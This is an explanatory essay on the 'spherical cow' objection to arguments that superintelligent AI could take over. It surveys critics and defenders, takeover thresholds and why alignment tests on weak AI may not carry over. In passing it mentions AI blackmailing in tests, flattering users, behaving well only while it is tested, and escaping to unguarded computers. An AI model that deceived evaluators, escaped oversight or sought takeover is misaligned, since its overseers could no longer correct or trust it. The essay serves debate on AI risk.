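# The "Spherical Cow" Objection to Arguments for AI Catastrophe

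## The argument for catastrophe and the three things it is said to leave out

The "spherical cow" objection is a criticism of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Many of those arguments ask the reader to imagine a single AI system, able to do whatever the scenario requires, loose in today's world. Critics expect that by the time anyone can build a very dangerous AI, people will have weaker AI systems working for them, experience of earlier failures, and better technology than today's. The name comes from an old joke about a physicist who simplifies a problem until the answer no longer fits it. It is an informal label for a family of criticisms made by different writers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, for instance, makes the same criticism without using the name when it contrasts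 the way technologies spread in the real world with the "frictionless environments" of spreadsheets and science fiction.

### The basic argument

The argument has no official text. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pieced an outline together from conversations with people who worry about existential risk ("x-risk", the risk of extinction or some equally permanent disaster), and then went looking for holes in it. By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The outline has three premises:

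1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems work towards will probably be as bad, to human eyes, as a universe with nothing in it.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it from humans.

"Goal-directed" here means roughly what it means for a chess program. Stockfish need not want to win, but it protects its queen and exploits mistakes as if it did. Grace's outline gives several reasons to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed in this sense. Systems that pursue a goal on their own are commercially valuable because nobody has to direct each step. Training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. And some theorists argue that a system whose choices conflict with one another will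 tend to remove the conflicts, and so become more goal-directed over time.

The premise about bad goals concerns alignment. An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* if it does not. Developers make modern systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. A bad goal can also look fine for a while. In Grace's example, an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue might earn the company a good deal of money before it had enough influence to raise revenue in ways that plainly harm everyone else. A system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to acquire energy, money and materials that humans are using.

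The premise about control makes this an argument about *takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes and humans cannot reverse it. Grace describes a rapid route and a gradual one. On the rapid route, AI destroys humanity, either because it is extraordinarily capable (perhaps after improving itself many times) or because minds only slightly better than ours could come up with sufficiently destructive ideas. The gradual route requires no dramatic event. Systems more intelligent than people accumulate power and resources more easily than people do, until they hold enough to decide what happens next.

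### Where unlimited ability comes in

Only one branch of this outline, the rapid route through extraordinary ability, relies on an AI without limits. An *arbitrarily capable system* is an imagined AI with no stated upper limit on its abilities, so it can do whatever the scenario needs. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but its abilities need not be unlimited.

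Writers shift between the two. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), the best-known recent statement of the case for catastrophe, describes a machine that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task"; the phrase appears in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. *The Problem*, an online statement of a similar case, uses a broader definition, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. It is hard to know what quantity "1,000 times smarter" refers to, and although a reader can infer from the figure that the machine would win, it doesn't explain how.

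The classic term for winning is *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a technological lead big enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper critical of Bostrom, reconstructs the claim as follows: any system with "sufficient intelligence" relative to its rivals will gain such an advantage and so decide what becomes of everyone else. The rivals can be people, governments or computers, all competing with one another.

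The word "sufficient" makes this claim close to true by definition, since an advantage too small for world domination would not be decisive. The claim leaves open whether any real system would have a decisive advantage. The advantage is also *relative*, so it shrinks when rivals improve, however able the leader is.

Grace makes a similar point with quantities. If all the new AI systems together are only slightly more capable than the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, they probably cannot take over the world. If they match a million present-day civilisations, they probably can, "at least in the 21st Century". Her proviso makes the answer depend on the date. The takeover threshold lies somewhere between those extremes. It is the level of ability at which an AI system could succeed in a takeover, given the world it is in.

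If a scenario stipulates that the AI can do anything, then the AI is above the threshold in every possible world, so nobody needs to do the calculation or describe the world at all. Objectors attack this step. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds it in the expectation that a superintelligence could perfectly predict the outcome of a battle, when people have so far learned about systems that complex only through slow, error-prone experiments. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained of an imagined "perfect omniscience". Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his own argument doesn't assume omniscience, only that AI keeps getting more intelligent and at some point passes humans.

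Grace makes it clearer how much the argument depends on ability by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". The premises about goals remain fairly plausible, since corporations pursue objectives that differ from humanity's. Yet few people expect corporations to cause human extinction. One could reasonably reply that corporations are not intelligent or coherent enough, or that the people inside them hold them back. But the original argument would then need a premise that AI differs from corporations in these respects, and someone would have to show that it does.

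### Stones, feathers and cows

In the joke, a dairy farmer whose cows give too little milk asks the local university for help. A team led by a theoretical physicist spends two weeks on the farm. The physicist leaves to write up the findings and returns with a solution that works only for spherical cows in a vacuum.

Physicists were telling the spherical cow joke by the 1960s, with some affection, because they do simplify this way and it often works. An *idealisation* is a deliberate falsehood introduced to simplify a model, and it is harmless only if the conclusion still holds without it. *Models in Science* (Frigg and Hartmann 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists frictionless planes and fully rational agents among the familiar examples.

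Suppose someone drops a stone from a roof 20 metres up. If we ignore the air, the distance fallen after *t* seconds is *s* = ½*gt*², where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so the stone should land after about two seconds. It does, because air resistance at that speed is tiny compared with the stone's weight. The formula also gives about two seconds for a feather, but a feather takes much longer to land because air resistance grows to match its weight almost at once.

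The assumption of no air is equally false for the stone and the feather, so its falsehood can't explain why the formula fails for the feather. The formula can also work for a feather. NASA's *The Apollo 15 Hammer-Feather Drop* (2018) recounts how the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather together at the end of the last Apollo 15 moonwalk. With essentially no air around them, they fell at the same rate. On Earth, the formula fails even for the stone if it is dropped from an airliner, because the stone stops gaining speed well before it reaches the ground.

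The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a condition, proposed by Laymon (1991), for when a conclusion about an ideal case carries over to a real one. As the real situation gets closer to the ideal, its behaviour must also get closer to the ideal behaviour. A puck on ice meets this condition, because the smoother the rink, the more nearly the puck glides as if there were no friction. Some systems do not meet it, because their behaviour in the ideal case is unlike their behaviour in any case close to it.

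This suggests checking two separate things in the argument about AI. One is whether takeover becomes steadily more likely as a system's abilities grow, which seems plausible enough. The other is how capable the first dangerous systems will be, and a thought experiment that starts with an extremely capable system gives no information about that.

### The three omissions

Critics say the imagined contest between one limitless AI and today's world leaves out three things. People would already have weaker, aligned AI systems that they could use for defence. They would also have learned from earlier AI failures. The *technology base*, meaning the tools, infrastructure, defences and institutions in place when the dangerous system appears, would have advanced beyond today's.

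Kraus raises versions of all three against the central story of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus argues that billions of highly competent AI agents could easily exist by the time there is a full superintelligence, and that the years before it could bring job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism that the public would notice. The world around Sable also hardly reacts to anything. It has no meaningful AI regulation, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics when the book came out.

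A recent episode gives some idea of how people react to such news. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he had worked on with the company's Claude chatbot. Common Dreams reported that within about a week Wang had issued his warning and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari had called for a pause in advanced AI development. That is more alarm than the story allows for, but alarm alone is little evidence that anyone could stop a system that was trying to escape.

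Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares partly address these matters in the book's online supplement. They reply that humanity would not know how to steer the other AI agents well enough to keep them on its side, and that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". So the charge of omission applies more to the story than to their whole position.

Even where the charge does fit, it proves less than it may seem to. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), a paper on how formal models could test claims about extinction, uses the example of a rocket to explain why. Alice is certain that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model that can test Bob's argument has to include the rocket's direction and travel time. If the model holds the Moon still, its result will always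 support Alice, whether or not the real rocket would land.

A scenario with one AI in a frozen world has the same defect. It contains no weaker AI systems, so it cannot show whether they would prevent a takeover. A critic who points out that they are missing still has to show that including them would change the result.

### A strong form and a moderate form

The strong form of the objection holds that the case for catastrophe fails without the simplification. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes this argument, calling the scenario's assumptions "fatally flawed" and adding that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also help design the vaccine. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons not to worry, includes a version that rests on the first omission alone. In this version, many AIs arrive at around the same time, have no special ability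 to coordinate, and find it in their interest to keep the existing economy and laws going, so they prevent any one AI from taking over.

This claim is demanding because the critic has to show both that the missing factors would reliably change the outcome and that no other route leads to the same outcome. Grace's outline already contains a gradual route that does not depend on exceptional ability. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* urges people in AI safety to write more concrete accounts of the danger, but it dismisses critiques that reject AI risk completely and offers short scenarios in which AIs are dangerous even without some of the more advanced powers.

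The moderate form of the objection is that the argument for catastrophe survives but supports less confidence. Grace considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but sees no way to conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 percent. Yudkowsky told a newspaper columnist that the man had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thinks this was premature, but also thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Someone who fully accepts the moderate form can still want governments to act.

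How much the missing factors should reduce confidence depends partly on whether they work independently. The taxonomy notes that weaker versions of several objections can combine, since their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous AI attempts a takeover, and that aligned systems, lessons from earlier failures and better technology each have a 30 percent chance of stopping it. If the three are independent, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. If instead all three work or all three fail, say because one undetected flaw in training could corrupt the defending AIs, hide the earlier failures and compromise the software everyone relies on, it succeeds with probability 70 percent.

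## The objectors' case: unlimited power is assumed, not shown

Most objectors have a more basic complaint than the three omissions. The scenario requires an AI that can do certain extraordinary things, but its author has not shown that any AI could do them.

### "After all, it's superintelligence"

In his 2026 essay *2023*, about views he formed three years earlier, the policy writer Dean Ball grants that most people in AI safety are too careful to say outright that a superintelligence can "do anything". But he objects to a habit of arguing as if it could. When someone doubts that an AI could perform some feat, the answer is that of course it could: "After all, it's superintelligence." The feat then becomes a reason to ban superintelligence.

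Ball calls this pattern tautological, meaning that the claim is true by definition. If "superintelligence" means an arbitrarily capable system, the claim that it could take over is irrefutable but uninformative about the machines companies are building. If the word keeps its usual meaning, the claim is informative and needs evidence. An author who switches between the two meanings can use the usual one to argue that such an AI is coming and the stronger one to argue that it would take over.

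The examples come from Yudkowsky, who has claimed that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. He has also described a superintelligence that designs a strand of genetic material, uses it to start building machines molecule by molecule, and takes over the world with them. Even if the AI knew more chemistry than every chemist, the plan would still depend on whether physics allows such machines and how many failed attempts it takes to get one working.

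Ball says that he too would support a ban on AI development if he thought AI could go almost instantly from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery of it. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about a question of fact, and they could agree about how much risk is tolerable and still disagree about the ban.

He goes well beyond the charge of tautology, arguing that a misaligned AI that wanted to take over "would still fail" even without special safeguards. He thinks takeover involves too many steps that need capital, deliberately hidden knowledge, dealings with unpredictable systems, and approval from human institutions. He adds that much knowledge comes only from slow experiments or exists only in the shared practice of organisations. He bases his confidence on these obstacles combined and doesn't claim that any one of them is decisive.

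The first reader to comment on Ball's essay replied that it demanded too much of AI. Ball argues that no intelligence could predict exactly where rivers will run on a planet that has yet to see rain, but the commenter says that seizing power doesn't require that kind of foresight. The commenter cites *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, in which the AIs rely on ordinary politicking, a large industrial build-up and bioweapons. The commenter agrees that takeover is unlikely if AIs cannot do every economically important job, such as building the machines that print advanced computer chips, since they would still need people afterwards. But people already build those machines, so the commenter says the implicit claim must be that AI will stall before it can do what human workers do, and that anyone who believes this should name the tasks it will never manage.

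This demand is fair. Ball names kinds of obstacles, but he doesn't say how capable an AI would have to be for them to stop mattering, so it is hard to know what would change his mind. His opponents have the same problem when they don't specify the AI's powers.

### What the theory failed to predict

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by acknowledging critics who say their work will destroy the world. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports its conclusion with parables about "idealized, ultrapowerful beings" instead of evidence.

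The objectors ask that a theory about how training shapes AI make predictions about existing systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is functionally unfalsifiable, because no observation could count against it until the superintelligence arrived.

On their account the theory has a poor record. Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that AI would develop through language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Nor did they predict that AI with today's command of language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. When it happened, they said their views had been compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues count several observations against the theory:

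- Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, often with new tools attached, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.
- OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.
- The misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a sign of "alien drives" looks human. Their examples include a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, a chatbot that praised Hitler and another that flattered its users. Blackmailers, antisemites and flatterers are all familiar human types.

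Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about everyday use by arguing that friendly talk is weak evidence about what a chatbot is really pursuing, because developers train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could reason the same way about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

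I'd trust the cookies too, because we know from long experience that coworkers very rarely poison people. We have no comparable experience of AI systems that could get away with harming us, so the analogy assumes the low starting probability that the two sides are arguing about.

### Why a weak AI might behave well

A commenter, S.K., replied to the essay point by point on LessWrong, an online forum where people first developed much of the case for catastrophe. The best reply concerns the missing plots. S.K. argues that no current AI can survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that tried would gain nothing. S.K. adds that leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them, and that a model that knows it cannot win might not try.

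How much, then, should good behaviour reassure anyone? Suppose a person starts out thinking it equally likely that today's AI is aligned or misaligned. The answer depends on how often a misaligned AI would have given itself away by now:

- If a misaligned AI would have stayed quiet 90 percent of the time, and an aligned one would have raised no alarm 99 percent of the time, a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 percent to about 48 percent.
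- If a misaligned AI would have stayed quiet only half the time, the same record lowers it to about 34 percent.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show where the two sides disagree. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on misaligned AI being clumsy enough to slip up somewhere in an enormous number of conversations, while S.K.'s depends on it being patient. The blackmail case fits neither argument well, since an AI shrewd enough to wait would hardly have blackmailed anyone in a test, and an AI that was easy to make friendly would not have done so either.

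The dispute over whether AI's drives are alien or human seems to matter less. S.K. suggests one truly strange drive, the fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o and some of Anthropic's Claude models developed, but also argues that human drives would be little comfort, given what ordinary people did in Nazi Germany. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, one commenter called alien preferences a red herring because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. The commenter also thought the essay should have answered the best version of the case for catastrophe, such as Bostrom's, in which an AI that pursues anything short of what humanity collectively wants is enough for disaster.

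Barnett and colleagues also challenge the theory behind the alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction and ended up with people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. *Gradient descent*, the procedure used to train AI, measures how wrong a model's output is and then nudges all of the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. They think this is closer to how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will predictably condemn it too.

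A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay, on the same forum, disputes the contrast. The commenter argues that developers adjust every number without choosing any of them, because they use a simple rule for scoring outputs and a simple rule for updating, both of which would easily fit into DNA. This is a good point about the rules, but it leaves out the training data, which carry a great deal of information about how people behave. Neither side has shown how precisely training fixes a system's goals.

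### Between powerless and all-powerful

An AI with bad goals still needs the power to act on them. Barnett and colleagues object to the book's sharp division between AI that is too weak to resist correction and AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which would not be easy to shut down like a tool but cannot easily conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar range, resisting control in some circumstances and failing in others, while people observe the problems and correct them. The example does not show that people would correct them, but it does show that something can be hard to control without being able to take over.

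S.K. replies that to reject the book's argument, a critic would have to believe that ultrapowerful beings are impossible (which S.K. considers very unlikely), that people can learn to align them by testing weaker systems, or that alignment carries over easily from weaker systems to stronger ones. But most objectors hold a position this list leaves out. They accept that ultrapowerful beings are possible but doubt that the first dangerous AI will be one.

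### One sudden event

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related criticism in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says the first false assumption of "AI doomers" is that superintelligence "is going to be an event". In the scenario he rejects, someone discovers the secret of superintelligence and switches on a machine that takes over because nobody has dealt with one before. He expects systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot to come first, and people to add safeguards as they build smarter ones. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He says that baboons and wolves have that wish, but that orangutans, which are nearly as smart as we are, do not.

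Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used this interview in a study of how guests on Lex Fridman's podcast argue about AI risk. They released it in December 2025 and later extended it to cover all but two of the first 493 episodes. The method is largely automatic:

1. Language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately break each argument into a conclusion and its premises. They label each premise by type, such as a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement.
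3. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares the two versions and settles on a final one.
4. The models pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and look for the premises that conflict. They then ask which conflicts are basic, in the sense that settling them would make others disappear.

In the extended version, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and classified 7,526 of the pairs as real disagreements. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked them against model-written summaries rather than the recordings.

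LeCun's premise is that doomers assume superintelligence will be a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. The study lists this premise as "factual", which in Truong and colleagues' scheme means that the speaker asserts it without supporting it by anything else in the argument, not that it is true. So LeCun's account of what his opponents assume is itself an assumption, and it fits some of them better than others.

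It fits Yudkowsky's argument quite well. In the version the study extracts from his interview, an AI finds security holes, escapes to a less guarded group of computers and improves itself unobserved until it can kill everyone. It doesn't fit the argument of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes superintelligence is uncontrollable and whom the study pairs with LeCun, because his argument contains no single event. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because people would have to keep extremely complex software free of bugs for a century or more while it rewrote itself, and they would face that difficulty even if superintelligence arrived gradually.

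Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement between these two men to three basic conflicts, over whether AI will develop gradually enough to manage, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people can invent countermeasures as they usually do when a failure allows no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so none of these is a conflict of values.

### A conclusion that outlasted its premises

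In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier also attacks the sudden jump, though she worries about superintelligent AI herself. She thinks the book's biggest weakness is one that Yudkowsky described in other people years ago. She calls Yudkowsky and Soares "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they don't revise their beliefs when new evidence comes in.

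Her best example concerns how people make AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI through training instead of crafting it by hand, and that this is a reason to expect strange values that nobody can control. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI, because he expected an AI's values to change drastically as it improved itself.

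If catastrophe is equally likely whether people grow AI or craft it, then learning that they grow it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk, so the book can use that fact as background but not as evidence. A defender of the book could reply that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, regardless of how people build it. Collier anticipates this and asks why, in that case, the book spends so long on how today's systems work.

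Collier thinks the book's argument depends mainly on fast *takeoff*, a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The central story relies on it, and she thinks the claim that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence does too. Yet the book gives it two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier observes that it has spent plenty of time there.

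Yudkowsky told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, but only to the extent that she finds it very hard to believe that, without a sudden jump, doom is certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail. Her criticism is compatible with a considerable chance of doom.

### How far the objectors go

These writers share a target, but they end up in quite different places.

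| Objector | Assumption rejected | View of takeover | Danger still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Enough intelligence removes every other obstacle | Highly unlikely; an attempt would fail | Misuse of AI, possibly catastrophic |
| LeCun | Superintelligence arrives as one event and wants to dominate | Will not happen | Safeguards that sometimes go wrong and need fixing |
| Barnett and colleagues | Training produces alien goals, and AI jumps from weak to all-powerful | No good evidence that it is close to certain | Flattery, and AI that games its targets |
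| Collier | Takeoff will be sudden | A serious worry, but not a certainty | Superintelligence itself |

Ball and LeCun hold something close to the strong form of the objection, while Collier holds the moderate form. Barnett and colleagues are harder to classify, because they find Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments meritless but conclude by disputing the claim that extinction is inevitable or nearly so.

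Even Ball leaves some room for doubt. He imagines a future version of Claude so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that people can hardly picture life without it, and asks how much harder it would be to align the next version, whose training data would show how dependent humans had become. He says nobody knows. But in that world, people would already have given AI systems much of the access that his list of obstacles assumes they lack.

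### A weak argument and a false conclusion

If the objectors are right that nobody has shown that the first dangerous AI would have unlimited power, anyone who expects catastrophe only because they assume such power should become less confident. Catastrophe could still happen, though, since a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it is weak.

We can put this more exactly. Let *T* be the event that a misaligned AI succeeds when it attempts a takeover, and let *U* be the event that this AI has, for practical purposes, unlimited power. Then

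P(*T*) = P(*T* | *U*) × P(*U*) + P(*T* | not *U*) × P(not *U*).

An AI with unlimited power succeeds by definition, so P(*T* | *U*) is 1, and someone who assumes *U* gets a probability of 1 for takeover. Suppose an objector persuades that person to lower P(*U*) to 0.2. If an AI with limited power would succeed one time in ten, the total probability of takeover is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent. If it would succeed half the time, the total is 60 percent. The tautology charge bears only on P(*U*), so it gives no information about how an AI with limited power would fare.

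So the objectors who expect takeover to fail need a further argument about AI with limited power. Ball offers a list of obstacles, and LeCun predicts that people will use good AI systems against rogue ones.

The charge of unfalsifiability has the same limits. An argument can be true even if no experiment can yet test it, and a commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay rightly says that logical arguments count as well as empirical ones. There may be good reasons for a danger to appear only in very capable systems. Still, reasoning can't make a conclusion more certain than its premises justify, and "the AI will be able to do whatever this requires" is a premise about the world. The confident claim that a superintelligence would fail can't be tested today either.

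The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In Truong and colleagues' study, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and needs extraordinary proof. This puts the whole burden on people who worry, but only if one already agrees that takeover is far-fetched. S.K. puts the burden on the builders, arguing that even if a superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia and a 20 percent chance of committing genocide, nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. By that standard, an objector who lowers the estimated risk from 98 percent to 20 percent has won most of the argument about probability but hasn't given a reason to build a superintelligence.

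## The defence of the simplification: a system needs only enough power to win

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not require an AI with unlimited power, only one with enough ability to beat whoever stands in its way. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president, have held this position for years. On this view, the all-powerful AI in the thought experiments makes the danger easier to explain, but the danger does not depend on it.

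### Enough to win

Stockfish cannot see every possible chess game to its end, yet it beats every human player. The rating system that chess federations use gives some idea of how much better a player has to be. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player should take this share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In chess, a lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 76 percent, 400 gives 91 percent and 800 gives 99 percent. *The Problem*, by MIRI's staff, quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, asking people to think of the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than we do.

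MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which answers a sceptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, accepts that computing power has limits. All the computers that could ever exist would not be enough to break a 2,048-bit encryption key by trying every possibility. But it argues that superior intelligence would win well short of any such limit. Cegłowski had pointed out that emus outmanoeuvred the Australian military in the 1930s. The response replies that repeated encounters favour the more adaptable side, and that people who once fought rats with clubs and cats now use traps, poison and birth control. Rats are a slightly awkward example because they are still with us, but the response suggests that people could probably wipe them out with an engineered disease if they weren't worried about the side effects.

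In *The Problem*, MIRI's staff also propose a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. They picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. They expect these scientists to beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

They accept that research involves more than thinking. A car that goes 100 times faster does not let anyone buy groceries 100 times faster, because the time spent in the shop stays the same. This concession can make a very large difference. Suppose that scientists now spend a share *f* of their time waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. If they think 10,000 times faster, their research speeds up by a factor of only

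1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/10,000).

The table shows how long the fast nation would then need to gain a lead equal to a thousand years of progress at our present pace.

| Share of research time spent waiting | Research speeds up by | Time to gain a thousand-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | About 5 weeks |
| 1 percent | 99 times | About 10 years |
| 10 percent | 10 times | About 111 years |

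MIRI's staff answer that clever researchers can manage with fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because every real test is so expensive. A mind that thinks fast enough could plan every project as carefully as a space probe. It could also work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments. A lead of much less than a thousand years might be enough. These are good reasons to expect shorter times than those in the lower rows of the table, but nobody knows how much shorter.

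Defenders of the simplification add that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover plans at once and would need only one to work. If twenty plans each had a 5 percent chance and the outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If all the plans depended on the same weakness, the chance would stay at about 5 percent. A plan that failed in public might also make the others less likely to work.

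Suppose a system with ability *C* can take over if *C* is greater than a threshold θ(*W*), where *W* stands for everything else in the world. The threshold argument shows that a finite *C* can be enough, but it gives no value for θ. The three omissions are all part of *W*. Aligned AI systems that repaired software or watched for suspicious orders would raise the threshold, and so would institutions that had learned from earlier failures. Technology could move it either way. Better vaccines would raise it, but factories and power stations that ran without people would lower it, since an AI that got rid of humanity would no longer lose its workforce.

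One could reply that the height of the threshold hardly matters, because AI will keep improving until it gets there. MIRI's staff point to Go, where within about a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But human players hardly improved during that year, whereas people facing a dangerous AI might already have been using other AI to improve their defences. In that case θ would rise along with *C*, and we can't tell from Go which would rise faster. Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, names three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, one of which is whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed.

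### Relativity and the burning tower

Yudkowsky answers complaints about simplified scenarios more sharply in a short post. He imagines someone explaining how aircraft fuel could melt a skyscraper, using a calculation that ignores relativity, and conspiracy theorists then spending a decade accusing that person of denying relativity.

Relativity makes no difference here to whether a tower stands or falls. By Einstein's formula, burning a thousand tonnes of jet fuel leaves products that weigh only about half a gram less than the fuel and oxygen that went in.

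A better objection is that the explanation gets the mechanism wrong, because burning jet fuel doesn't get hot enough to melt structural steel. The tower can still fall, because steel loses much of its strength far below its melting point and the fire only has to weaken it enough. MIRI believes something quite similar about superintelligence, that the dramatic version assumes more than the conclusion needs. But we can say this about the tower only because engineers have measured how steel behaves when it is hot.

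In the post, Yudkowsky was also defending a different simplification from the three omissions. Critics had mocked the *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined superintelligence that wants only paperclips and uses up the world to make them. He replies that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples would score each plan by a sum, say twice the paperclips plus three times the staples, and an AI with a hundred goals would use a longer sum. Unless some term in the sum stands for people living good lives, the AI has no reason to leave them anything. He thinks training AI on human writing makes such a term more likely, but still not likely.

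Barnett and colleagues would dispute that last step, but Yudkowsky defends his idealisation in the right way. He shows why the extra goals don't change the answer, and his opponents can see exactly which step to attack. He doesn't show the same for rival AI systems, lessons from earlier failures or better technology. Physicists know in advance when they can ignore relativity, because its effects depend on the square of an object's speed divided by the square of the speed of light. Nobody has a similar ratio for a contest between an AI and a changing world.

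### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares also use relativity to make the opposite point. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine that aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's mechanics want to accept. Their theory has made a huge number of correct predictions, and the only signs of trouble are small, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. But the theory breaks down near the speed of light, so the delivery would fail.

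Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers are in the position of those scientists. They divide time at the takeover threshold. *Before* is the period when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone. *After* is the period when a superintelligence, or a group of them, could do so if it preferred to. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can safely test an alignment method only Before, when people would survive a failure.
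2. The method has to work After, when the AI has a real option of taking over.
3. Having that option changes the AI's situation, so a method that passed every test may still fail.
4. If it fails After, nobody gets a second try.

Their example is a coworker called Bob whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first test whether he abuses power by making him mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up or deny him the job, so he faces a very different choice from a real dictator who can send the army to intimidate parliament.

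A developer might try to make the test more realistic by convincing a weaker AI that it has a chance to take over, then training it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled. Being told that it has a weapon is different from building the weapon itself and understanding it in detail. A developer with a good enough theory of how AI systems think could instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power. But that theory would be untested, and an AI that grew into a superintelligence, or built smarter successors, might no longer think the way the theory described.

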